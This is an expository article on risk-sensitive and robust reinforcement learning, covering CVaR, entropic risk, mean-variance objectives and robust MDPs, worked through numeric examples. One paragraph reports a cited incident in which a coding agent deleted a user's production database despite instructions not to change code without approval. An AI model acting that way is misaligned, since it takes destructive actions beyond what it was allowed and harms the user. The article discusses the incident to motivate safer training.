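# Risk-sensitive and robust reinforcement learning for cautious agents

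## Two ways to make an agent cautious

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The usual aim is the highest average reward. This can be the wrong target where a rare failure would do serious harm, as in medicine or driving, so researchers have developed two families of methods for making agents more cautious. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning keeps the agent's model of the environment and gives extra weight to the bad outcomes it predicts. In robust reinforcement learning, the model may be wrong, so the agent plans for the worst environment in a set of candidates.

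### States, policies and returns

Both families build on the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the environment is in some state s. The agent chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to the next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. In a pest-control example from Petrik's (2023) lecture slides, *Safe RL*, the state is the pest population and the weather, the action is the kind and amount of pesticide, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide.

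The return is the total reward of one run. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Since the transitions are random, the return is random too, and the same policy can do well in one run and badly in another.

The standard objective is the policy with the highest mean return. Dynamic programming finds it by working backwards. Write V(s) for the best mean return that an agent can get starting from state s. Then

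V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. This is the Bellman equation, and both kinds of cautious agent change something in it or around it.

To solve the equation, the agent needs the transition probabilities, which it rarely has outside of games and textbooks. Instead, it has a best estimate from past data or a simulator, called its nominal model. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, use "nominal problem" to mean planning as though one set of transition probabilities were exactly right. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, observed that planners normally did this even when the probabilities came from limited historical data, ignoring the estimation errors although the best policy can be quite sensitive to them.

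### What the mean leaves out

Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways. A slow method always gives a reward of 8. A fast method gives 10 if it succeeds, but it fails with probability 0.05 and then gives −20. This is an MDP with one decision and one random transition. Outcomes here are rewards, so a disaster is a large negative number. Much of the literature uses costs instead, so its cautious agent minimises the largest expected cost rather than maximising the smallest expected reward.

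The fast method has a mean of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, so a risk-neutral agent, which considers only the mean, prefers it to the certain 8. Over twenty typical runs, the fast method beats the certain 8 by 2 nineteen times and falls short by 28 once, which leaves it 10 ahead. The mean is a reasonable guide if somebody can absorb the losses and will be around for the next twenty runs, but a poor one if one failure ends the series or each run happens to a different person. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that has the best result for most patients but seriously harms a minority, who get no benefit from the good average. Petrik's slides illustrate the same point with three pesticide policies that all have a mean profit of $1,000 per season but very different spreads around it.

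The problem is now a practical one for language models that act as agents. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite a widely reported incident in which a coding agent deleted a user's production database despite being told not to change code without approval. They attribute part of the problem to the training objective. Acting straight away usually works and saves effort, while checking first takes a little extra effort every time, and the rare catastrophe has little effect on the average. They show this in a two-choice problem whose risky option ends in catastrophe with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives a high reward. A policy trained with GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's mean, learned to choose the risky option.

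One remedy is to penalise failure more heavily. This works in the example, where raising the loss from 20 to 40 lowers the fast method's mean to 7.5. But somebody has to choose the penalty, and Rigter warns that adding large penalties makes reward design, already difficult, even harder and makes it unclear what the agent is optimising for. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts, so, as Dong and colleagues point out, once the penalty dominates that spread, a bigger penalty hardly changes the update.

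### Two grounds for refusing the fast method

An agent can be made cautious without changing the rewards, by changing how it compares the two methods. One such agent accepts the failure probability of 0.05 but ranks methods by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction alpha of returns. At alpha = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and smaller values mean more caution. (Some writers use the opposite convention and would call level 0.1 level 0.9.) About five of every hundred runs of the fast method fail, so at alpha = 0.1 the worst ten consist of five failures at −20 and five ordinary successes at 10, for an average of −5. The slow method always returns 8, so the agent prefers it. It would do so at any alpha below 0.75, where the fast method's CVaR is less than 8.

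Another agent compares means, as the risk-neutral agent does, and gives the tail no extra weight, but it treats the failure probability of 0.05 as uncertain. Perhaps the estimate rests on a few dozen trials, which show only that the probability is no higher than 0.10. The models that the agent considers possible form its ambiguity set, and it scores each method by its lowest mean across that set. With a failure probability of 0.10, the fast method has a mean of 7, so this agent also chooses the slow one. It would choose the fast method if every failure probability in the set were below the break-even point of one in fifteen, or about 0.067.

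So far the two agents behave the same way, but they respond differently when circumstances change. If the second agent learns that the failure probability is exactly 0.05, its ambiguity set shrinks to a single model and it takes the fast method, even though one run in twenty ends at −20. Rigter makes the general point that a robust agent of this kind is averse to uncertainty about which MDP it is in, but neutral towards chance within each one. The first agent's weakness is that it takes its nominal model to be true. If it is only mildly risk-averse, with alpha = 0.8, the fast method scores 8.125 under that model, which is high enough for the agent to choose it. But if the true failure probability is 0.10, the correct score is 6.25.

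An agent can also be cautious in both ways at once. CVaR at level 0.1 under a failure probability of 0.10 gives the fast method a value of −20, since the worst tenth of runs now contains only failures. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the two layers separate when combining them. They imagine a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 percent but is unsure of the income distribution. The policymaker could merge all the candidate distributions into one and look at its bottom 5 percent, or work out the bottom-5-percent average under each candidate and then average over the worst half of the candidates. Han and colleagues prefer the second method, mainly because it stays clear which part of the caution addresses inequality and which addresses uncertainty about the distribution.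 The second method does seem easier to interpret, but it requires the designer to set two levels instead of one.

### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists named this difference well before reinforcement learning researchers needed to. They use "risk" when the probabilities are known, as they are for a fair roulette wheel, and "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown. Writers use "uncertainty" less consistently. The economist Frank Knight used it for unknown probabilities, while Iyengar, following the custom in decision analysis, uses it for known ones.

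*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates risk aversion with a choice between 50 for certain and a 0.05 chance of 1,000. Both options have a mean of 50, and people know the odds, but most take the 50 because they dislike the risk.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic example of ambiguity aversion. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person chooses an urn to draw from and wins $100 if the ball is a given colour. Many people choose the first urn both when the winning colour is red and when it is black. No single probability assignment can explain both choices, because it would have to make red and black each less likely than one half in the unknown urn. Ellsberg considered such choices deliberate and orderly. He thought people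 who make them act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimate, without actually expecting the worst.

The fast method can also be pictured as an urn of a hundred balls, which holds exactly five failures for the risk-sensitive agent and anywhere up to ten for the robust agent. The robust agent is stricter than Ellsberg's subjects because it acts on the worst composition in its set, however implausible. Rigter considers this the main shortcoming of the approach, since the agent may perform worse in nearly every case to guard against a very unlikely one. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on who chooses the set and what evidence they use.

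### Chance and ignorance

Machine-learning researchers make a closely related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance of the environment and can be reduced with data. In Petrik's farm example, the weather is aleatoric and the pests' response to a pesticide is epistemic. Petrik assigns risk-averse methods to aleatoric uncertainty and robust methods to epistemic uncertainty. This is a convention more than a rule, since Rigter also applies CVaR to both sources at once by putting a probability distribution over the possible MDPs.

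More data affects the two agents differently. Suppose 100 trials of the fast method produce 5 failures. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval, by the normal approximation, reaches up to about 0.09, and the worst-case mean is about 7.2. With 10,000 trials and 500 failures, the interval ends near 0.054, the worst-case mean is about 8.4, and the robust agent switches to the fast method. The agent with CVaR at level 0.1 still refuses, and more trials at this failure rate won't change its choice, because it is avoiding the risk of failure itself rather than uncertainty about the failure rate.

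The two also differ over many runs. Over ten thousand runs, good and bad luck even out, so the fast method will average close to 8.5 if the nominal model is right. If the real failure probability is 0.10, it will average close to 7, and more runs won't raise that average. This is why Rigter regards the robust objective as the natural one for a policy that will run many times in the same environment.

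More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, which matters for any agent that enters unfamiliar situations. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem with two situations and a hidden coin toss. In the familiar situation, where all the training data comes from, outcomes are coin flips independent of the hidden toss. In the unfamiliar one, the hidden toss determines the outcome. However much data a learner gathers in the familiar situation, it still has one full bit of uncertainty about the unfamiliar one, which a single observation there would remove. Young also shows that when a small fraction of the data does come from the unfamiliar situation, n observations barely help unless that fraction is at least on the order of 1/n. Similarly, a million trials of the fast method in dry weather may provide no information about how often it fails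 in the rain.

Others doubt the distinction more broadly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two terms are too few for what machine-learning researchers want to express, and that giving them too many meanings has caused confusion. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps the terms, provided that one states which resource, such as more data, is supposed to reduce the uncertainty. The tasks that Dong and colleagues built show why this condition is sensible. A small share of episodes contain a hidden hazard that the user's request doesn't hint at. An agent that acts at once has to treat the hazard as chance, but one that can run a check first can find out with little effort whether it is present.

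### Where the two traditions came from

Risk-sensitive planning goes back to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* of 1972. They used an exponential utility function and maximised the "certain equivalent" of the reward, the sure amount that a decision maker values as highly as the random total. When risk aversion is mild, the certain equivalent is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat the paper as the first in the field and the source of its name, and note that many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean the exponential criterion specifically.

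The robust tradition is nearly as old. In 1973, Satia and Lave confined unknown transition probabilities to a set. Iyengar (2005) objected that the early work did not explain how to construct the set, and that solving the resulting problem took at least ten times the computation. He and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui, whose journal paper appeared the same year, built the sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that planning against them takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe the problem as a game in which nature picks the transition probabilities that hurt the controller most. Iyengar took his theory from economists, among them Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose 1989 model of choice by worst-case expected utility accommodates the choices that Ellsberg described.

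The two literatures developed largely separately for a long time, but their agents can be hard to tell apart. The CVaR agent gives the fast method a score of −5, which is also the plain mean of a method that fails half the time. That score alone doesn't show whether the agent averaged only the worst outcomes or assumed a much worse environment. Han and colleagues note that the two approaches are equivalent under certain conditions and that few studies treat them together, and in 2023 Petrik still listed their unification as an open research question. The proofs and experiments therefore need to establish when the two agents act alike and when they differ.

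## Theory of objectives over the distribution of returns

A risk-sensitive agent has to reduce all the returns that a policy might bring, with their probabilities, to one number that it can maximise. Applying caution to each reward separately, by giving losses more weight than their size, can miss the risk of a large total loss, as *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) shows. Suppose one option costs $1,000 today, and another costs nothing with probability 0.9525 and otherwise $1,000 a day for twenty days. A cautious person may well take the first option, because the second can cost $20,000. But an agent that values each day's reward separately counts the second option as twenty possible losses of $1,000, each with probability 0.0475. These add up to 0.95 of a loss, so the agent prefers the second option to one certain loss,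 whatever weight it gives to losing $1,000. It ignores the fact that the twenty losses come together, which only affects the distribution of the total. Most researchers therefore apply the risk measure to the return.

### Penalising variance

The simplest correction to the mean, which Harry Markowitz proposed for investment portfolios in 1952, is to subtract a multiple of the variance. The agent maximises

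E[R] − lambda × Var(R),

where R is the return and a larger lambda means more aversion. The fast method's successes lie 1.5 above its mean and its failures 28.5 below, so its variance is 0.95 × 1.5² + 0.05 × 28.5² = 42.75. The slow method has none. The agent switches to it once 42.75 × lambda exceeds the fast method's lead of 0.5, at a lambda of about 0.012.

The penalty works well here because almost all the variance comes from the failures, but unusually good outcomes add to the variance too. Suppose an agent with lambda = 0.3 can take a sure 0 or an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble can't turn out worse than the sure 0, but it has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 and the agent turns it down. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give a condition that prevents this. With lambda = 1/2, if no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1, the score matches a utility-based measure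 that never ranks a worse option higher. For other values of lambda, the limit is 1/(2 × lambda), or about 1.7 at lambda = 0.3. The gamble's good outcome exceeds this limit because it is 5 above the mean, while the fast method's successes stay within it.

Over several steps, the same fault can lead an agent to throw reward away. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep its total close to the average. In one of their examples, the first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses to receive either 0 or 1 more. If it must keep the variance at zero, its best policy is to take the 1 after a 0 and the 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. Always taking the 1 would never give a lower total, and would give 2 in half of the runs.

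The example also shows that the best policy may depend on past rewards, which makes planning hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy reaches a given mean with a variance under a given limit, so no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof uses a standard NP-hard problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They turn the list into an MDP in which half of all runs end at once with a total of 0. In the other half, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, so a planner that could always find a zero-variance policy could also solve the splitting problem.

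Mean-variance optimization stays hard even when the numbers are small if the policy cannot depend on the accumulated reward. If it can, and rewards are whole numbers, the planner can fix the mean and find the smallest E[R²] by linear programming. This works because E[R] and E[R²] are linear in the probabilities of reaching each state, although the variance is not. The running time grows with the size of the largest reward rather than with its number of digits, so the method is practical for rewards like 8, 10 and −20 but less practical for a company's balance sheet in cents. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the problem as lacking an efficient method and proposed a new algorithm, but the hardness result limits what any algorithm can do in the worst case.

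### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion avoids both the perverse choices and most of the computing. The agent maximises the entropic risk

ERM_beta(R) = −(1/beta) log E[exp(−beta × R)],

in which each further unit of loss counts for more than the last. At beta = 0.01, the fast method is worth about 8.27 and the agent takes it. At beta = 0.05, it is worth 6.79 and the agent chooses the slow method. The switch comes just below beta = 0.02. The mean-variance approximation for mild risk aversion, with beta/2 as the multiplier, gives 8.29 at beta = 0.01. At 0.05 it gives 7.43, well above the correct value, because variance alone does not reflect how lopsided the fast method's outcomes are.

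Planning is easier because the exponential of a sum is a product. Rewards the agent has already earned multiply the score of every remaining option by the same factor, so they don't affect which option is best. The general form of this is called the tower property. The agent can compute the entropic value of what follows each possible next state, then take the entropic value of those values, and get the same result as evaluating the whole return at once. The ordinary mean also has this property, which is why the Bellman equation works. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) note in *RASR* that among convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, the entropic family is the only one compatible with step-by-step planning in this way.

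The drawback is that the effect of a given beta depends on the units of reward. If every reward is five times larger, the fast method gives 50 or −100 and the slow one gives 40. An agent with beta = 0.01 chose the fast method before, but now values it at about 34 and chooses the slow one. Hau and colleagues state the rule as ERM_beta(c × R) = c × ERM_(c × beta)(R), so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect on choices as multiplying beta by c. Petrik considers entropic risk often impractical for this reason and because a given beta is hard to interpret.

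Discounting changes the scale as well. A reward t steps ahead shrinks by γ^t, so the agent's effective risk aversion towards it is beta × γ^t. Hau and colleagues put this into the Bellman equation:

V_t(s) = max over a of ERM_(beta × γ^t) [ r(s,a) + γ V_(t+1)(s′) ].

They proved that the resulting policy is optimal. It needs no randomisation and no memory of past rewards, but it depends on the time step because the agent plans to be less cautious later. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent with beta = 0.05 has to choose between the two methods at every step. Although the job stays the same, the agent plans to use the slow method for the first nine steps and the fast method from then on, once its effective beta has fallen to about 0.019.

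If the agent instead goes back to its full beta each time it decides, it will abandon its plans. In another of Osogami's examples, an agent must accept either a 0.3 chance of paying $1,000 in one year or a 0.1 chance of paying $2,000 in two years. It discounts by a factor of 0.92 a year, and its beta is 0.001 per dollar. Today, the earlier payment is worth about −$373 and the later one about −$367, so it chooses the later one. Just before the first year is up, the values are about −$415 and −$425, so it switches to the earlier one, though it has learned nothing new.

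The conflict disappears if the agent's beta decreases as planned or the agent doesn't discount. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) showed in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that with undiscounted total rewards, one fixed rule is optimal at every time step if every run eventually ends. They suggest that the undiscounted total may be the better criterion for many risk-averse problems.

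Entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes the dependence on units. It is the largest value of ERM_beta(R) + log(alpha)/beta over all positive beta, where alpha plays a similar role to the level of CVaR. An agent can optimise EVaR by optimising ERM_beta for many values of beta and keeping the best result. EVaR never exceeds CVaR at the same alpha and can be much lower. At alpha = 0.1, the fast method has an EVaR of about −16.6 and a CVaR of −5.

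### Conditional value at risk

CVaR takes some care to define. A common definition is the mean return given that the return is at or below its alpha-quantile. Petrik warns that this is incorrect when returns take only a few distinct values, and the fast method shows how large the error can be. Only 5 percent of runs fail, so the 0.1-quantile is 10. Every run is at or below 10, and the supposed tail average is the ordinary mean, 8.5, instead of −5. A formula that goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, avoids the problem:

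CVaR_alpha(R) = max over z of { z − (1/alpha) E[(z − R)⁺] }.

Here z is a threshold and (z − R)⁺ is the shortfall, which is how far the return R falls below z, or 0 if it doesn't. For the fast method at alpha = 0.1, a threshold of 8 gives 8 − 10 × 0.05 × 28 = −6, and a threshold of 10 gives 10 − 10 × 0.05 × 30 = −5. Above 10, successes also fall short of the threshold and the score drops steeply, so the maximum is −5. The best threshold is the alpha-quantile, so maximizing over z also gives that quantile.

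If one return is at least as high as another in every outcome, CVaR scores it at least as high. Doubling the rewards doubles the score, so the ranking of policies doesn't depend on the units of reward. But CVaR lacks the tower property, which means that the CVaR of the total return can't in general be computed by applying CVaR one step at a time. Dynamic programming over the original states may therefore miss the best policy.

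Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* shows how to optimise this objective by solving ordinary MDPs. The threshold z and the policy are both chosen to maximise the objective, so the agent can fix z first and find the policy that minimises the expected amount by which the return falls short of z. This is an ordinary MDP if the state also includes y, the amount the agent still needs to reach the threshold, which is all the extra information it needs about its past. The value of y starts at z and becomes (y − r)/γ after a reward r. The agent then repeats this for other thresholds and keeps the best result.

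Suppose the choice between the two methods is the agent's last. The better method then depends on y. When y is between −20 and about 9.5, the slow method has the smaller expected shortfall. Above about 9.5, the slow method is certain to fall short and the fast method has the smaller expected shortfall, so the agent takes more risk once it is far enough behind. If the agent is more than 20 ahead of the threshold, it can't fall short with either method, and the two are equally good under CVaR.

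Bäuerle and Ott tested the method on a casino game with five rounds. The gambler starts with 5 units, can bet any whole amount up to what they hold, and wins each round with probability 0.8. Betting everything every time maximises the mean, and ends with 160 units about a third of the time and otherwise with nothing. This was still the best policy at an alpha of about 0.88. At about 0.42, the best policy had a tail average of 9.6 units in simulation, compared with 0 for betting everything. At 0.025, the best policy is never to bet, which keeps the 5 units. They describe the computation as quite hard in practice, since each candidate threshold requires solving an MDP and the score can have several peaks as the threshold varies.

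### Plans that the agent abandons

Planning for CVaR can also produce policies that the agent will later want to drop. Suppose that, before the agent chooses a method, there is a 0.08 chance of an accident that lowers the return by 30, and that the agent does not discount. At alpha = 0.1, its best plan is to use the slow method if there is no accident and the fast method if there is one. This plan has a CVaR of −15.6, while always using the slow method gives −16. An accident puts the run in the worst tenth whatever the agent does next. CVaR is the plain average of the returns in that tenth, so after an accident the plan uses the method with the higher mean return.

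Now suppose the accident happens. If the agent recomputes the CVaR of the rest of the run, again at alpha = 0.1, the fast method is worth −5 and the slow method 8, so it chooses the slow method. This reversal of a plan that already accounted for the accident is called time inconsistency. It is hard to say which choice is right. The original plan does better by the designer's standard, but many people would want an agent that has just had an accident to be careful.

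Bäuerle and Ott's example shows a different problem. Alpha is 0.5, and a run starts badly or well with equal probability. After a good start, the agent can either avoid any further cost or incur a small, pointless one. Both policies have the same CVaR, because the run stays in the better half even with the pointless cost. From the second step, however, the policy that incurs it is plainly worse. Bäuerle and Ott suggest measuring the agent's caution by the threshold rather than by alpha. An agent that keeps its original threshold and updates y as rewards come in has no reason to change its plan.

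### Static and iterated risk

The CVaR in these examples is static, since the agent applies it once, to the return of the whole run. With iterated risk, the agent applies the measure again at every step to the value of what follows:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ CVaR_alpha(V(s′)) ].

Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010) set out equations of this kind for a broad class of risk measures. An agent that uses them is consistent over time and needs no extra state variable. In the accident example, it plans to use the slow method in both cases and does so, which lowers its static CVaR only from −15.6 to −16.

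An iterated score is hard to interpret. Osogami describes a journey that takes 10 minutes in normal traffic, which has probability 0.9, and from 20 to 80 minutes in busy traffic. With a reward of −1 per minute and alpha = 0.5, the static CVaR is −18, the average over the worst half of all journeys. In the iterated version, the traveller learns about the traffic just before leaving. The worst half of the busy journeys averages −65. Combining this with −10 for normal traffic and taking the worst half again gives −21. Both calculations use the same distribution of journey times and differ only in when the traveller learns about the traffic. Petrik lists it as a drawback of iterated risk that two policies with identical distributions of returns can get different scores.

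The gap between static and iterated CVaR can become very large over many steps. Suppose an agent does the job 1,000 times. Always using the slow method gives a total of 8,000, while always using the fast method gives an average total of roughly 8,100 even in the worst tenth of series. The fast method therefore has the higher static CVaR at alpha = 0.1, although it has the lower one for a single run. Its iterated CVaR is still −5 per run, or −5,000 in total. In a comparison of methods for static EVaR in Petrik's slides, policies optimised for iterated CVaR scored lower on all five test problems than a policy that ignored risk.

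Iterated risk may still suit a system in which a different person bears the outcome of each step, since one person's good luck does not make up for another's loss. According to Delage's *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (2025), a static measure is easy to interpret but can be inconsistent, while an iterated measure is consistent but can be hard to interpret.

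### Learning the tail from samples

So far the agent has had its nominal model and only needed to plan. CVaR is harder for an agent that learns from experience, because bad outcomes are rare. The most popular approach is a policy gradient, in which the agent collects a batch of runs and adjusts its policy to make actions from better runs more likely. For CVaR, it uses only the worst alpha fraction of the batch. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that alpha is often between 0.01 and 0.05, so the agent discards 95 to 99 percent of its experience.

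Training only on the worst runs may also discard those the agent should learn from, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". In their guarded maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step. The short route crosses a zone where, with probability 0.2, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This route has the best mean return, but the long route has the best CVaR. At alpha = 0.05, the worst runs are those in which the agent met the guard or never found the target. Successful runs along the long route score too well to be included, so the agent doesn't learn from them.

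In some cases learning stops completely. Suppose an agent with alpha = 0.01 starts by choosing the fast and slow methods equally often and collects 400 runs. About ten fail, so the worst 1 percent is four runs at −20. The standard gradient weights each run by its distance below the alpha-quantile, but the quantile is also −20, so every weight is zero. The agent learns nothing from about 99 in 100 such batches, although giving up the fast method would raise its CVaR from −20 to 8. Greenberg and colleagues proved that when the fraction of runs sharing the lowest return exceeds alpha, the chance of escaping this plateau shrinks exponentially with the batch size and with the square of the excess. If a quarter of runs share the lowest return, alpha is 0.05 and each batch has 400 runs, the chance of escape within a million updates is below one in ten million.

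The method starts training with alpha = 1, so that the agent learns from successful runs, and gradually lowers alpha to the target. Meanwhile, a separate sampler learns which conditions lead to bad runs, such as a guard with high demands, and generates them more often. The algorithm reweights the runs to correct for this oversampling. If the sampler could draw runs exactly from the tail, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most alpha times its usual value, which would make up for the discarded data. In tests on the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task, the method learned faster than the standard CVaR gradient and reached both a higher CVaR and a higher mean. It requires some control over the training conditions, so it suits training in a simulator better than training in the field.

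### Estimating the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning uses every run to estimate the full distribution of returns for each state and action, instead of only the mean. The return from one state is the reward plus γ times the return from the next. To update its estimate for the current state, the agent takes its estimated distribution for the next state, multiplies the returns by γ, adds the reward, and moves the current estimate towards the result.

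Agents commonly store the distribution as a list of quantiles. To learn the quantile at level q, the agent raises its estimate by a small step proportional to q when a sample lands above it, and lowers it by a step proportional to 1 − q when a sample lands below. The estimate settles where a fraction q of the samples lie below it. With twenty evenly spaced quantiles, at levels 0.025, 0.075 and so on, the lowest one for the fast method settles at −20 and the others at 10. The two lowest average −5, which is the correct CVaR at alpha = 0.1. With only five quantiles, at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, all five settle at 10, so the estimate misses the failures. A cautious agent therefore needs closely spaced quantiles in the lower tail, where it also has the fewest samples.

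Even with a perfect estimate, an agent that picks the action with the best CVaR for the remaining return in each state will choose the slow method after the accident and miss the best static plan. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) deals with this by adding the accumulated reward, called "stock", to the state, much as Bäuerle and Ott did. Without the stock, planning over return distributions can optimise only expected-utility objectives, which do not include CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues found that distributional methods for CVaR have limitations similar to those of the gradient methods.

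### What agents can learn efficiently

Iterated measures are easier to learn because the agent can update its estimates one step at a time. Delage describes a version of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state, for a measure called the expectile. This is the number that minimises the average squared error when errors count more for returns below it than for returns above it. If they count nine times as much, the fast method's expectile is about 0.36. Since the expectile minimises an average, the agent can approach it with a small correction after every sample. With a finite number of states and actions, the estimates converge to the correct iterated values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size at a suitable rate.

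Theorists have also worked out how much data is enough when the agent has a simulator that returns a sample next state for any state and action. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives the best known bound for iterated CVaR as roughly

S × A / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴ alpha²),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted error. Halving alpha quadruples the data. The bound for iterated entropic risk contains the factor (exp(beta/(1 − γ)) − 1)², which grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. With beta = 0.1, going from 10 such steps to 100 raises the exponential from 2.7 to about 22,000, before squaring. By these bounds, the measure that is easiest to plan with is the most expensive to learn over long horizons. In October 2026, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity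 for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tightened the entropic bound for a simple method that estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then plans as if they were exact.

Many agents have no such simulator and learn from one continuous stream of experience. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, studied this case for tasks that never end, where the agent uses exponential utility and optimizes its risk-adjusted average per step. The Bellman equation here multiplies values where the usual one adds them, so the agent has to solve an eigenvalue problem. It repeatedly applies an estimate of the Bellman operator to its values and rescales the result. They proved that the data needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², the first such guarantee for model-free learning in this setting. The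 constants depend on the problem, and the proof assumes that the agent can always reach every state from every other.

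## Theory of worst-case objectives over environment models

A robust agent scores each policy by its lowest mean return across the ambiguity set, so its objective is

max over policies of [ min over P in the ambiguity set of E_P[R] ],

where P is a complete set of transition probabilities for the environment and R is the return. An MDP with this objective is a robust MDP.

### A game against nature

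Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents the problem as a zero-sum game. The agent first commits to a policy, which may depend on everything it will have observed. Nature then sees the policy and picks the model under which it has the lowest mean return. Whichever model in the set is true, the agent's mean return will be at least the value of the game, so this approach is useful even if the real environment isn't hostile.

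If nature can choose the next-state probabilities separately for each state and action, the best guaranteed value satisfies the robust Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where P(s,a) is the set of candidate distributions for that state and action. The inner minimum is the only change from the ordinary equation.

Suppose the fast method can now end in three states: success, with a value of 10; a delay, with a value of 4; and failure, with a value of −20. The nominal probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and there is no discounting or immediate reward. The nominal mean is 8.2, so an ordinary agent prefers the fast method to the slow method's certain 8. Now suppose each probability can be wrong by up to 0.03. The lower limits are 0.87, 0.02 and 0.02, which leaves 0.09 to assign. In the worst case, 0.06 of this goes to failure, which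 raises it to its upper limit of 0.08, and the remaining 0.03 goes to the delay. The worst distribution is 0.87, 0.05 and 0.08, with a mean of 7.3. The slow method is still worth 8, so the robust agent chooses it and V(s) = 8.

A planner repeats this update for every state until the values converge. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary planning, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1 percent of its starting size within 44 passes.

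### Rectangular sets

The update finds a worst-case distribution separately for each state and action. The result is correct only if these choices together form a model in the ambiguity set. Iyengar called this property rectangularity. Similarly, in a rectangle, any permitted width can be combined with any permitted height.

Rectangularity makes planning tractable because it lets nature choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states. Once the agent has fixed its policy, nature's problem is itself an MDP, in which the actions are these choices and the reward is the agent's loss. Dynamic programming can therefore find nature's best response.

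In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for every state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) studies the broader class of s-rectangular sets, where nature chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. The agent can sometimes exploit such a link by randomising. Suppose the fast method comes in two variants whose failure probabilities add up to 0.10, and nobody knows how they divide. If the agent commits to one variant, nature gives that variant the full 0.10 and the mean is 7. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it fails with probability 0.05 whatever the split, and the mean is 8.5, which beats the slow method. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature could give both variants 0.10 at once, so the coin wouldn't help, and there is always an optimal policy that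 doesn't randomise.

Grand-Clément proves that if an s-rectangular set is closed and convex, neither the agent nor the adversary that chooses the model gains by moving second. The agent's best policy is then also an ordinary optimal policy for one particular model in the set. The solution can still involve irrational probabilities. In one example with two states, two actions and rewards of 0 and 1, the agent should choose the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

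### When states share an unknown

In practice, one unknown often affects several states. Suppose an agent has one job at each of two sites. The fast method fails in wet weather at the first site and in dry weather at the second, so the two failure probabilities add up to 0.10, again with an unknown split. The fast method's mean at each site is 10 − 30 × the failure probability, so using it at both sites gives 20 − 3 = 17 for every split, while the slow method gives 16. A planner that uses the robust Bellman equation ignores the link and assumes a failure probability of 0.10 at each site, so it values the fast method at 14 and chooses the slow one.

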